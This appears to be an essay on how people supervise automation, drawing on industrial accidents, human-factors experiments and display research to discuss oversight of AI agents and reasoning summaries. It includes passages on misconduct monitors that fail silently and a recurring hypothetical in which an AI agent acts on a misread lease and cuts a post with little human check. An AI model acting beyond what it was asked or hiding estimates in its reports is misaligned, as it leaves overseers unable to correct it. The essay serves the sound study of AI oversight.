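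In its final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) called for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties to replace the voluntary guidelines of the time. The US Congress provided for such rules in 2005. A later standard, which took effect in 2018, addresses this exact fault by requiring grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm processing fails.

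The closest analogy in AI is a missing reasoning summary, which was common when the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra. If the treasurer sees no summary for five minutes, the model may have had nothing to report, the summariser may have failed, or the software may have lost its connection. A provider's misconduct monitor has a similar problem, because the absence of an alert could mean that it found nothing or that it never examined the run. If the software displayed "summary unavailable", the treasurer would at least know that she could no longer follow the model's reasoning.

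### The Royal Majesty: an estimate mistaken for a measurement

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The next night it ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

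The ship used GPS to find its position. About 52 minutes after departure, the connection between the receiver and its antenna separated enough to cut off the satellite signal. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's speed and heading. This method does not account for wind, waves or currents. The NTSB explained that wind and waves from the east-northeast were steadily pushing the ship off its route.

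The displays on the bridge still showed the ship on course. The receiver showed a small "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" for no valid satellite position, but the officers didn't act on either. The autopilot's software couldn't detect that the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, so it treated the estimated position as a satellite position and steered by it.

The autopilot also had an alarm for disagreements between positions, and the crew had set its limit at 200 metres, according to an NTSB (1995) letter. The ship ended up more than a hundred times that distance from its route without triggering the alarm. Such a check is useful only if the things it compares can go wrong separately. The autopilot was comparing the receiver's position with its own estimate, but by then both were based on the same compass and speed readings, so they shared the same error and agreed.

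For about 33 hours, the officers had the wrong position for their ship. It drifted from its intended track by an average of only about half a mile an hour, so there was no sudden change to notice.

The crew could have avoided the grounding by turning the ship, and they had several chances to discover that they needed to. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system on the bridge, had the right position all along, but nobody properly compared it with the GPS. In the last hours, the officer on watch failed to find a buoy that should have marked the route, but told the captain he had seen it. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track. According to Professional Mariner, lookouts then reported high red lights that shouldn't have been there, and later "blue and white water dead ahead". The officer acknowledged the report of white water but did nothing. The ship ran aground at about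 10.25 p.m.

Before finishing its investigation, the NTSB urgently advised ship operators to review the design of their bridge systems. The Royal Gazette reported in *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding* that at least 200 other ships had the same system. The NTSB later concluded that the GPS receiver should have been set up to send its current mode to the autopilot. It also found fault with the international standards for designing, installing and testing these systems, and for training officers to use them.

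A reasoning model can also replace a measurement with an estimate. If it can't open the lease, it may estimate the rent from last year's accounts and carry on. A summary that gives the annual rent as £19,200 looks the same whether the model read the figure or estimated it. Checking the budget's totals against that figure wouldn't reveal an error, because they all depend on it, just as the ship's two positions depended on the same instruments. By analogy, a summary should mark estimates more prominently than with two letters in the corner of a display.

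### What these accidents cannot show

Investigators examined these events because they ended badly, so the reports can't show how much a misleading display raises the risk of an accident. Suppose 80 per cent of serious accidents involve a misleading display. If 80 per cent of all control rooms have such displays, the displays don't raise the risk. If only 20 per cent of control rooms have them, an accident is 16 times as likely in those rooms as in the others. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to inspect the control rooms where nothing went wrong.

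The reports contain hints that poor displays were common on ordinary days. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the Three Mile Island control room. At Texas City, most of the 17 startups of the same tower in the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressures and liquid levels, and BP hadn't investigated them as near misses. Davis-Besse had the same valve failure as Three Mile Island without a disaster. People can evidently work with poor displays for a long time without disaster, which may be one reason they tolerate them.

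Hindsight also shapes the reports. Investigators calculated the last column of the Texas City table after the accident, when they already knew which of the hundreds of readings mattered. It makes the danger look obvious, but nobody in the control room had those figures. At Three Mile Island, investigators had help from a data recorder that the manufacturer had installed temporarily for the plant's startup and never removed.

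Investigators don't always agree on how far back to trace an accident's causes. BP's final report on Texas City treated its employees' failure to follow procedures as a critical factor (EHS Today, *BP*, 2005), and the company fired several of them (EHS Today, *CSB on Refinery Blast*). The CSB thought this kind of explanation missed the underlying causes, including years of cost-cutting.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) attributed the blackout to the decisions and failures to act of people and organisations, not to faulty equipment. It gave "the alarm processor failed" as an example of what was not a cause. This is a fair objection to treating any of these accidents as simply a display problem, because somebody had to buy the alarm system, test it and decide who would hear about a fault.

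The reports also cannot separate the effect of the displays from that of the other problems. At Texas City, the board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. He was running three units, which BP had estimated would take about ten and a half hours of a 12-hour shift even in normal conditions. An experienced supervisor left at 10.47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody with the right experience took over. BP had also cut its central training staff from 28 people to eight. The operator might well have compared the two flow screens if he had been less tired and busy, or might have noticed the imbalance despite being tired if he had had a better screen.

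Training was also a problem in the other accidents. The President's Commission found that the Three Mile Island operators' training had not prepared them for what happened. The blackout task force blamed inadequate training and poor communications at FirstEnergy, and the NTSB considered the training standards for ships' officers inadequate. These findings make it harder to apply the accidents to AI, because a small charity's treasurer has no control-room training but also has a much simpler process to understand.

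Better information might not have been enough. FirstEnergy's operators heard about the failing lines by telephone, and a lookout told the officer on the Royal Majesty about the water ahead. They had good evidence but trusted their displays instead. The treasurer might likewise trust a summary that seemed to be in order over a colleague's remark that the rent looked high. To find out how strong this tendency is, researchers need controlled experiments that change the display but keep the workload and training the same.

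## What experiments find about people who watch instead of steer

When a machine takes over a job, the people who used to do it often stay on to supervise. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this leaves them with the hardest interventions and takes away the practice they need to make them. In what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem, operators who watch a process without controlling it lose awareness of what it is doing and eventually lose skill. Experiments support this fairly well for simple laboratory tasks, but researchers disagree about whether it holds for trained professionals, and there is much less evidence about people who supervise AI.

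### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. In her account, designers see operators as unreliable, so they automate everything they can. The operators get the tasks the designers couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, which nobody at FirstEnergy did for over an hour. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this either, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

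She also saw a more basic problem with asking people to check a computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, so the person can't verify each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If operators are to follow the decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that they can keep up with, even if this is less efficient. The treasurer would have the same difficulty even if she could read the whole raw trace, since a model can write thirty thousand tokens much faster than she can check them.

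An operator who takes over needs to know what is happening now and how to do the job, which Bainbridge treated separately. Learning the current state takes time, and operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has only been watching may have to act without that knowledge.

Skill fades over a longer period if people don't use it. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while one who is out of practice tends to overshoot and correct, like the tank operator with an out-of-date gauge. The out-of-practice operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

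Bainbridge suspected that automated plants were coping because their supervisors had learned the work by hand, something later generations wouldn't have done. Some operators seem to have understood the value of practice. She knew of one automated plant where the night operators switched to manual control whenever no managers were around.

Her paper was an argument that drew on other people's research, and it left a lot to test.

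### Detecting a fault by hand or by eye

One test is to give people the same faults to find but let only some of them control the system. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, did this with 18 participants. Some used a hand control to make a cursor follow a moving target on a screen, while others watched an autopilot do it. From time to time, the computer changed how the cursor responded, so that controlling it took much more anticipation. Participants pressed a trigger when they noticed a change.

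A conference version, Kessel and Wickens's *The Internal Model*, describes the design in more detail. The experiment lasted six days and had three groups. The first group controlled the cursor for three days and then watched for three, the second did the reverse, and the third watched throughout. If a participant missed a change, the system returned to normal after six seconds.

The participants who controlled the cursor detected changes faster and more accurately than those who only watched it. Their advantage was about five times as large as in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which everyone had done both. The advantage shrank but didn't disappear when participants also had to steady a second cursor with the other hand.

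Skill transferred only from controlling to watching. People who had controlled the cursor first were better at watching than people who were new to the task. Familiarity with the equipment alone doesn't explain this, because the group that watched for all six days did no better in the second half. People who had watched first had at most a small advantage on their first day of controlling, and it wasn't statistically reliable.

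This supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations. If the analogy holds, a treasurer who has drafted ten budgets herself will read a model's progress updates more critically than a successor who has only approved budgets.

The analogy is limited, though. Kessel and Wickens thought that part of the advantage came from the sense of movement and effort in the hand, which had to work differently when the system changed. Someone reading a reasoning summary gets no such physical cue. The changes were also frequent. Each 150-second trial contained about five, so a participant met roughly 75 in a day of 15 trials. The experiment therefore measured how well people find faults when they expect one about every half a minute. A treasurer whose model has produced good budgets for months has much less reason to expect a fault.

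Controlling a system doesn't always help people notice faults. MITRE, a US research organisation, reviewed earlier studies that seemed to favour automatic control. Workload may partly explain why studies disagree, since a busy pilot may have no attention left for faults. Bainbridge described research by Ephrath and Young in which people did better with manual control when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

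### Recovering after the automation fails

After a fault is noticed, someone has to take over. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested this with a navigation task. People worked with an expert system (a program that gives advice or makes decisions in a specialised area) that had more control in some versions of the task than in others. When the system failed, they had to decide for themselves.

After the automation failed, people who had worked with more of it took longer to make decisions, and these delays went together with lower situation awareness. Intermediate levels of automation, which kept the person involved, seemed to do less harm. MITRE reproduces this comparison of automation levels. Endsley and Kiris suspected that people absorb less when they receive information passively than when they have to use it.

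A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), tested a range of automation levels in a more dynamic task. Situation awareness tended to be better with more automation. Experiments of this kind are small, so it makes sense to look at them together.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 analysis that three of them carried out with another researcher. They combined the results of 18 experiments to test what they call the lumberjack effect (the higher the tree, the harder it falls). They expected more automation to improve performance while the automation worked, and to leave people worse off when it failed.

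To rank very different systems, they divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage. The model in the budget run covers all four, since it opens the lease, works out the annual rent, decides to cut a post and deletes it from the spreadsheet.

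For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people did with them. They measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau. With an allowance for ties, this is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(P-T_1)(P-T_2)}}$$

Here *P* is the number of pairs of systems, *C* is the number that both rankings put in the same order, *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. A tau of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

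Suppose an experiment compares three systems. People recover equally well when either of the two less automated ones fails, but worse when the most automated one does. In two of the three pairs of systems, recovery is worse with the more automated system, and in the third it is tied, so tau is $-2/\sqrt{3\times 2}$, or about −0.82.

The averages across experiments were as follows.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
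|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |

The benefit of automation is clearer than the harm. Five of the nine experiments on recovery found that people did worse after more automation. Five experiments found that more automation reduced situation awareness, four found no effect and two found that it improved awareness. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

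The losses were concentrated at the point where systems went from only gathering or analysing information to also choosing what to do. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the average for recovery fell to −0.90. The researchers attribute this to people keeping a better understanding of the situation when they have to choose an action themselves.

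This is probably the most useful finding for anyone designing an AI agent, but the evidence for it is weak. Only two of the six experiments measured how well people took over after a breakdown, and the same small group of researchers ran both.

If the finding does hold for AI, it matters who makes the choice as well as who carries it out. A model that reported a deficit and asked the treasurer what to do would give her a reason to look at the figures, and she might then notice the rent. A model that cut the post and explained itself afterwards would give her much less of one. (Approving a plan falls somewhere in between, and it has its own research.)

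### Do trained crews have the same problem?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, think researchers have generalised too far from students doing simple tasks. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only 4 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise.

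The four experiments show little sign of the expected trade-off. More automation improved routine performance in one, made it worse in another and had no clear effect in the other two. The three that examined situation awareness found no loss of it.

However, these experiments are poor evidence that the problem is absent. Only one of them, a study of 20 experienced air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a failure. The controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than without one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.14), and the meta-analysis recorded all such results as zero.

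Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a more direct test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. In a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, licensed operating crews used a computer system that guided them through procedures with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Workload and performance during failures didn't change detectably.

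*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) presents several simulator studies. In one, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, with operators who weren't used to that kind of automation. The researchers found 17 probable cases of crews losing track of the process, but after experts examined those cases, they concluded that the expected losses of performance had not occurred. In another, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and didn't affect performance during failures, but most of the participants were engineers working alone, not licensed operators working in crews.

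Wickens and colleagues replied to the 2020 paper with five objections. They accepted that their meta-analysis had lacked realistic studies, but didn't think this experiment was a fair test.

The objection to the measure of situation awareness is strong. After each scenario ended, the crews rated how important various readings were, which doesn't show whether they knew the readings at the time. The operators at Three Mile Island presumably knew that the relief valve was important, but they thought it was closed.

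The experiment also had only eight crews. Suppose automation does slow recovery, and each crew has a 75% chance of doing worse with more of it. A simple test that counts crews would be significant at the usual 5% level only if at least seven of the eight did worse. That would happen about 37% of the time, so the test would usually miss the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning used a more sensitive analysis, but a null result from eight crews still can't show that the effect is absent.

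Wickens and colleagues also objected that a valve in the plant had failed, while the automated procedure system kept working. This seems a less convincing reason to set the results aside. Real automation often works as designed and still goes wrong because of what it depends on. The Royal Majesty's autopilot steered correctly by a false position, and a reasoning model that misreads a badly worded lease is in a similar situation. However, the crews never had to manage without the system, which is the situation the meta-analysis had tested. Every scenario also involved a valve that stayed open, so the crews may have expected it after the first one.

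The other objections were that the experiment didn't measure routine performance for comparison with performance during failures, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the crews' opinions. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased, even though their measured performance didn't get worse. They may have noticed a real weakness that an experiment with only eight crews couldn't detect, or they may have disliked the more automated versions.

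Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), again warning designers about the lack of evidence from complex workplaces. The warning is fair, because Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open. But Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment doesn't show that trained crews are immune to the lumberjack effect, which is mostly untested in complex professional work.

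People who supervise AI don't fit neatly into either group. The treasurer is more like the students in that she has no crew, no simulator and no training in supervision. But she knows the charity's finances, while the students had only just learned their tracking task. Ordinary drivers who supervise partly automated cars might be a closer comparison, since they also know the task and have little training as supervisors. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but that the literature doesn't agree on how it affects their mental workload.

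### How people supervise coding agents

Most evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from usage records rather than controlled experiments. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. Newer users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions.

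Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work that the agent does before it stops and hands back to the user.)

Anthropic's interpretation is that people at first check each action before it happens, and later let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and the extra interruptions are a sign that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention, but they don't show that these users supervise better. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. People who use the agent hundreds of times may also have different jobs from those who try it ten times.

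The figures also leave out errors that nobody noticed. If the treasurer never interrupts, her record will look the same whether her model did excellent work or had the wrong rent.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. That is longer than the half hour Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet display, and probably few people try. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This helps when the model detects that it is unsure, but nothing would prompt it to ask about a lease it had misread with complete confidence.

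*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives some idea of how well people understand work that an AI does for them. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

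Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who only had it write the code. But participants chose their own approach, so other differences between them could have caused the gap.

The assistant answered questions in a chat window and didn't work on its own for long periods, so the experiment didn't test how well people supervise an agent. It is still relevant, because someone who can't explain the errors in a task they just completed is badly placed to correct a model doing the same kind of work. The developers were also learning something new, so the experiment doesn't show whether people lose skills they already have.

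### Losing skill over months

The best-known evidence on that question comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and after that they did some examinations with it and some without.

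In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

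This is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument, but the study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to start using AI, and no comparison group carried on without it, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. Critics pointed to the workload. The centres did 795 of the examinations in the study before AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

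The results with AI give another reason for caution. After the AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. If the AI helped at all, something else must have lowered detection. That could have been a loss of skill that affected examinations both with and without AI, but a change in workload or patients would produce the same pattern.

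Even if exposure to AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They might have got used to waiting for the computer to highlight something and searched less actively without it. A habit like that could disappear after a few days without AI, while a lost skill would take longer to recover. The study didn't follow the doctors through a period without AI, so we can't tell which happened. A better experiment would randomly choose which doctors start using AI, test all of them without it at intervals, and then withdraw the AI to see how quickly they recover.

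Loss of awareness and loss of skill need different remedies. Someone who has lost track of a single run can catch up if they have time and can see the relevant information, which depends partly on good displays. The treasurer could do it in a few minutes by opening the lease and the spreadsheet. But if she has forgotten how to build a budget, those documents may not be enough.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't practical. The treasurer could similarly draft part of the budget herself before she looks at the model's version. This would take up some of the time the model was supposed to save, and it would be hardest to justify when the model was doing well, even though she would then be getting the least practice at correcting it.

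## Displays that show the state of the process

A supervisor who has lost track of a process needs a display that shows its true state. Engineers have worked on such displays for decades and tested some with professional operators in realistic simulators. The best evidence is for displays that show how a plant's measurements should relate to one another, which help mainly with faults that nobody planned for. There is much less evidence for displays of an AI model's reasoning. Most of these also depend on an account produced by a model, whereas plant displays use readings from instruments.

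### Ecological displays

A typical control-room screen is a diagram of pipes and tanks with a reading beside each part. The operator has to work out what the readings mean together. Nobody did this at Texas City, even though the inflow and outflow were both available. Ecological interface design reduces this work by displaying the physical constraints of a process, so that a fault appears as a broken relationship between readings.

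Suppose one pipe adds 5 cm of water a minute to a tank and another removes 3 cm. Water doesn't vanish, so

$$\text{change in level}=\text{inflow}-\text{outflow}=5-3=2\text{ cm a minute}$$

The level starts at 50 cm and should rise to 52, 54, 56 and 58 over four minutes, but it rises to 52, 54, 55 and 56. Nothing looks wrong on an ordinary screen, because both flows are steady and the level is still rising within its normal range. An ecological display might draw one line for the expected rate of rise and another for the actual rate, and the lines would separate in the third minute.

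The operator then knows that 1 cm of water a minute is unaccounted for, but not why. The tank could be leaking, or one of the flow meters could be misreading. The operator needs another measurement or a look at the tank to tell which.

Vicente and Rasmussen (1988) proposed the approach in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*. They wanted displays to support practised reactions, rule-following and problem-solving without making people think harder than the task required. To decide what information to display, designers first describe the plant at several levels, from its purpose, through the physical laws that govern it, down to its pumps and valves. Rasmussen called this description an abstraction hierarchy. *Designing for Adaptation* explains that designers then try to draw the information so that experienced workers can see a problem instead of having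 to calculate it. For example, a prototype nuclear display in *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time* shows the supply of cooling water, the demand for it and the difference between them.

*Integrated System Design* lists controlled experiments on process control, by Vicente and his colleagues among others, in which ecological displays led to better performance than existing ones. Most were laboratory simulations, so they did not show whether professionals would benefit in a real control room.

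*Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) reports a test of professional operators on an industrial simulator. One group used their plant's current displays, a second used an ecological display based only on how the plant works, and a third used an ecological display that also included information about the operators' tasks. Both ecological groups finished faster and took fewer control actions than the group with the current displays, but only the group with task information diagnosed faults better and scored higher on performance.

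The nuclear industry's version of this test used a full simulator of a working boiling water reactor. For *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (2008), Lau, Jamieson and colleagues recruited six licensed crews from an identical plant. The crews used three kinds of display for the turbine side: a computer version of the original wall panels, an improved version with small trend graphs, and an ecological design. The plant's procedures covered the faults in three of the six scenarios but couldn't resolve those in the other three.

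An expert watched each turbine operator and awarded points for actions that matched a solution written in advance. The researchers then adjusted the scores for workload. The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in helping operators notice an unanticipated fault before the first alarm. They made little difference when procedures covered the fault. They also made little difference to how well operators handled an unanticipated fault after the alarm, although the theory behind the displays predicted an improvement there.

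Burns, another member of the team, led a separate analysis of situation awareness in the same experiment. The ecological displays again had an advantage over the traditional ones only when operators couldn't rely on procedures.

This is the result that matters most for supervising AI, because a treasurer has no written procedure for a misread lease. The evidence for it is limited, because with six scenarios and three displays, the main finding comes from six operators whose crews each used the ecological display for only one unanticipated fault.

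Ecological displays can also perform worse than standard ones. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an ecological display for anaesthetists. Three people using it missed a patient's blood loss, which everyone using the standard monitor recognised. The display's designers studied where people had looked, then rearranged the screen. Ecological displays also take time to learn. In *The effect of display type on process control performance* (2009), operators detected problems quickly with ecological displays but hadn't fully mastered them after brief training.

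A more basic limit is the quality of the instruments, because a display that calculates relationships from readings depends heavily on having the right ones. One experiment compared an ecological display with a conventional plant diagram. When the plant had plenty of sensors, people diagnosed failures best with the ecological display. With the bare minimum of sensors, that advantage disappeared because their performance fell much further with the ecological display than with the diagram.

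Industry has reported much larger gains from redesigned screens, though from a weaker test. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006) describes a trial with 21 operators at an ethylene plant. The new design showed trends, alarms and several levels of detail together. Operators who used it noticed 48% of events before an alarm, compared with 10% for the others. They took an average of 10.6 minutes to deal with events, compared with 18.1. But the two groups worked in different units of the plant, and each used its own unit's simulator and the screens it had used for years, so differences between the units could account for some of the gap. The consortium that developed the design also ran the research.

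### Predictive displays

A predictive display shows where a process is heading. The software takes the current state and runs a model of the process forward from it. In the simplest version the model just extends the trend:

$$\text{predicted level}=\text{current level}+\text{rate of change}\times\text{time ahead}$$

If the tank is at 60 cm and rising by 3 cm a minute, the display predicts 75 cm in five minutes. This prediction is correct only if the rate doesn't change. If the operator has just set the inlet valve to close slowly, the display will warn of an overflow that isn't coming, unless its model includes the valve.

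In the remote-control work that Sheridan reviewed, predictions made up for a delay, whereas in a control room they are meant to give the operator time to act. *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface* (Yin, Wickens and colleagues, 2015) studied them on the kind of schematic diagram that plant operators already use.

In an experiment with a simulated power plant, people responded faster to faults when the screen showed how the readings had changed over time, whether or not it also showed a forecast. A plain record of the past may therefore provide much of the benefit of a predictive display.

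People are also poor judges of which display helps them. In another experiment, 18 airline pilots estimated when a reading on a dial would reach its alert level. One dial showed only the current value, the second added the value from five seconds earlier, and the third added a prediction for five seconds ahead. The pilots preferred the predictive dial, but their estimates did not support using it. In tests of a small icon that combines a reading with its trend, people could effectively oversee about five times as many readings. Again, people's first guesses about which display would work best were wrong. This matters for AI because the main trial of a reasoning display relied on users' ratings.

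The closest thing AI products have to a predictive display is the model's own announcement of what it will do next. A forecast for a tank comes from an equation that engineers can test against thousands of past readings. They could also test a model's announcements, using software that compares each one with the tool call that followed and shows the treasurer how often the two matched. She would then know how far to rely on "next, I will look for savings", but not whether looking for savings was sensible.

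### Showing what the automation is doing

A plant display shows the process, but the operator may also need to know what the automation is doing to it. Automation transparency means displaying what an automated system is doing and why. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that "transparency" has almost the opposite meaning in some other fields. For example, engineers who build remote-controlled robots call a system transparent when it works so smoothly that the user doesn't notice it.

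Skraaning and his co-authors illustrate the difference with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. The company assumed the software would work reliably in the background, so it didn't mention it in the pilots' manual or training for the new model. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots fought a system they could not see or understand.

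It is sometimes reasonable to hide what automation is doing. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid without showing the driver how, and it saves many lives. Showing everything can also overload people. But it is hard to decide in advance which systems will never need a person's help.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* outlines a three-level model of transparency that many designers follow. The display first shows the system's purpose and intentions, then its reasons, then the expected outcome. For the budget run, these might be "balance next year's budget", "cut a part-time post because rent has caused a deficit" and "reserves will be stable by March". The treasurer's screen could show all three even if they were based on the wrong rent. She would be much more likely to notice the error if the reason included the rent figure.

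Laboratory evidence on transparency is mostly favourable. Van de Merwe's *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* includes a systematic review of 17 experiments. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people supervised automation or responded to its proposals, though the results varied with the task and the type of system. Van de Merwe's own tests, on ships that avoid collisions automatically, also found effects on awareness and performance but not on workload.

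Two meta-analyses of the experiments disagree. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises one by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, and made people depend more on the automation. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. That result doesn't rule out a benefit, but it suggests that designers can't count on one.

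The evidence for the three-level model is weaker than its popularity suggests. Skraaning and his co-authors reviewed the experiments and found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single display. The effects on situation awareness were few and small. They thought it was too early to call the model validated.

The most realistic tests are three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). In the first two, the screens showed what the automation was doing at the level of individual components, such as controllers and safety interlocks, and the crews appeared to benefit. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and special displays showed its activity, but the benefit did not appear.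 Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about assuming that transparency will help with automation that acts more like an agent.

The reason may be that a component has a simple state. An operator who sees whether an interlock is blocking a valve can use that information immediately. An automated procedure has a history, a current step and a plan, and keeping track of them is a separate task. A reasoning model is much more like the procedure than the interlock.

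### Telling better judgement from greater trust

Transparency can make people both more reliant on automation and more accurate, so an experiment has to separate the two effects. Suppose a treasurer must accept or send back each of 100 budgets, of which 80 are sound and 20 contain a serious error. The table compares her results without a display, with a display that only makes her more trusting, and with one that helps her judge the budgets.

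| | Sound budgets accepted | Faulty budgets accepted | Right decisions | Faulty budgets caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 70% | 50% | 66 | 10 |
| Display that only raises trust | 90% | 78% | 76 | 4 |
| Display that helps her judge | 90% | 20% | 88 | 16 |

In the second row, she makes more right decisions than before but catches fewer than half as many errors. As with the monitors that Guan and colleagues tested, simple accuracy is misleading when most of the work is sound.

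Researchers can avoid this problem with a measure of sensitivity:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is the share of sound budgets she accepts, *F* is the share of faulty ones she accepts, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. The score is about 0.5 in each of the first two rows and 2.1 in the third. The display in the second row changes how willing she is to accept a budget, but she is no better at telling sound budgets from faulty ones.

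In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people with a more transparent display were better at telling whether the automation's advice was good. They also made correct decisions faster and reported more trust. But adding the automation's confidence in its advice didn't make people more accurate.

Other attempts to tell people how much to trust a system have done no better. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that transparency helped but that feedback meant to correct people's level of trust added nothing. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* reports that, in a cancer-detection task, people who learned how accurate the AI was relied on it too much and did worse. These experiments are few and use different tasks, but they suggest that a display should show the basis for a decision instead of a reliability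 score. "Lease, page 2: £4,800 per quarter" would be more useful to the treasurer than "92% confident".

Even a good display won't help everyone. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), more transparency improved accuracy for people who scored higher on a measure of attention, but not for those who scored lower. A treasurer who checks her screen between phone calls may be closer to the lower scorers, whatever her abilities.

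### Reasoning that users can read and edit

A reasoning summary is a form of automation transparency for a system that nobody fully understands. In 2020, Skraaning and his co-authors anticipated something like it when they described a compromise between showing operators the full workings and hiding them. Operators would receive a simplified rationale for the decisions of otherwise opaque automation. Skraaning and his co-authors knew of no established method for designing such displays.

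Users don't necessarily read a model's reasoning when they can. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 people who used chatbots more than once a week, and 11 of them rarely or never reviewed a model's reasoning. The researchers built a prototype called HIPPO that turns the chain of thought into a tree of topics, which users can change before the model answers.

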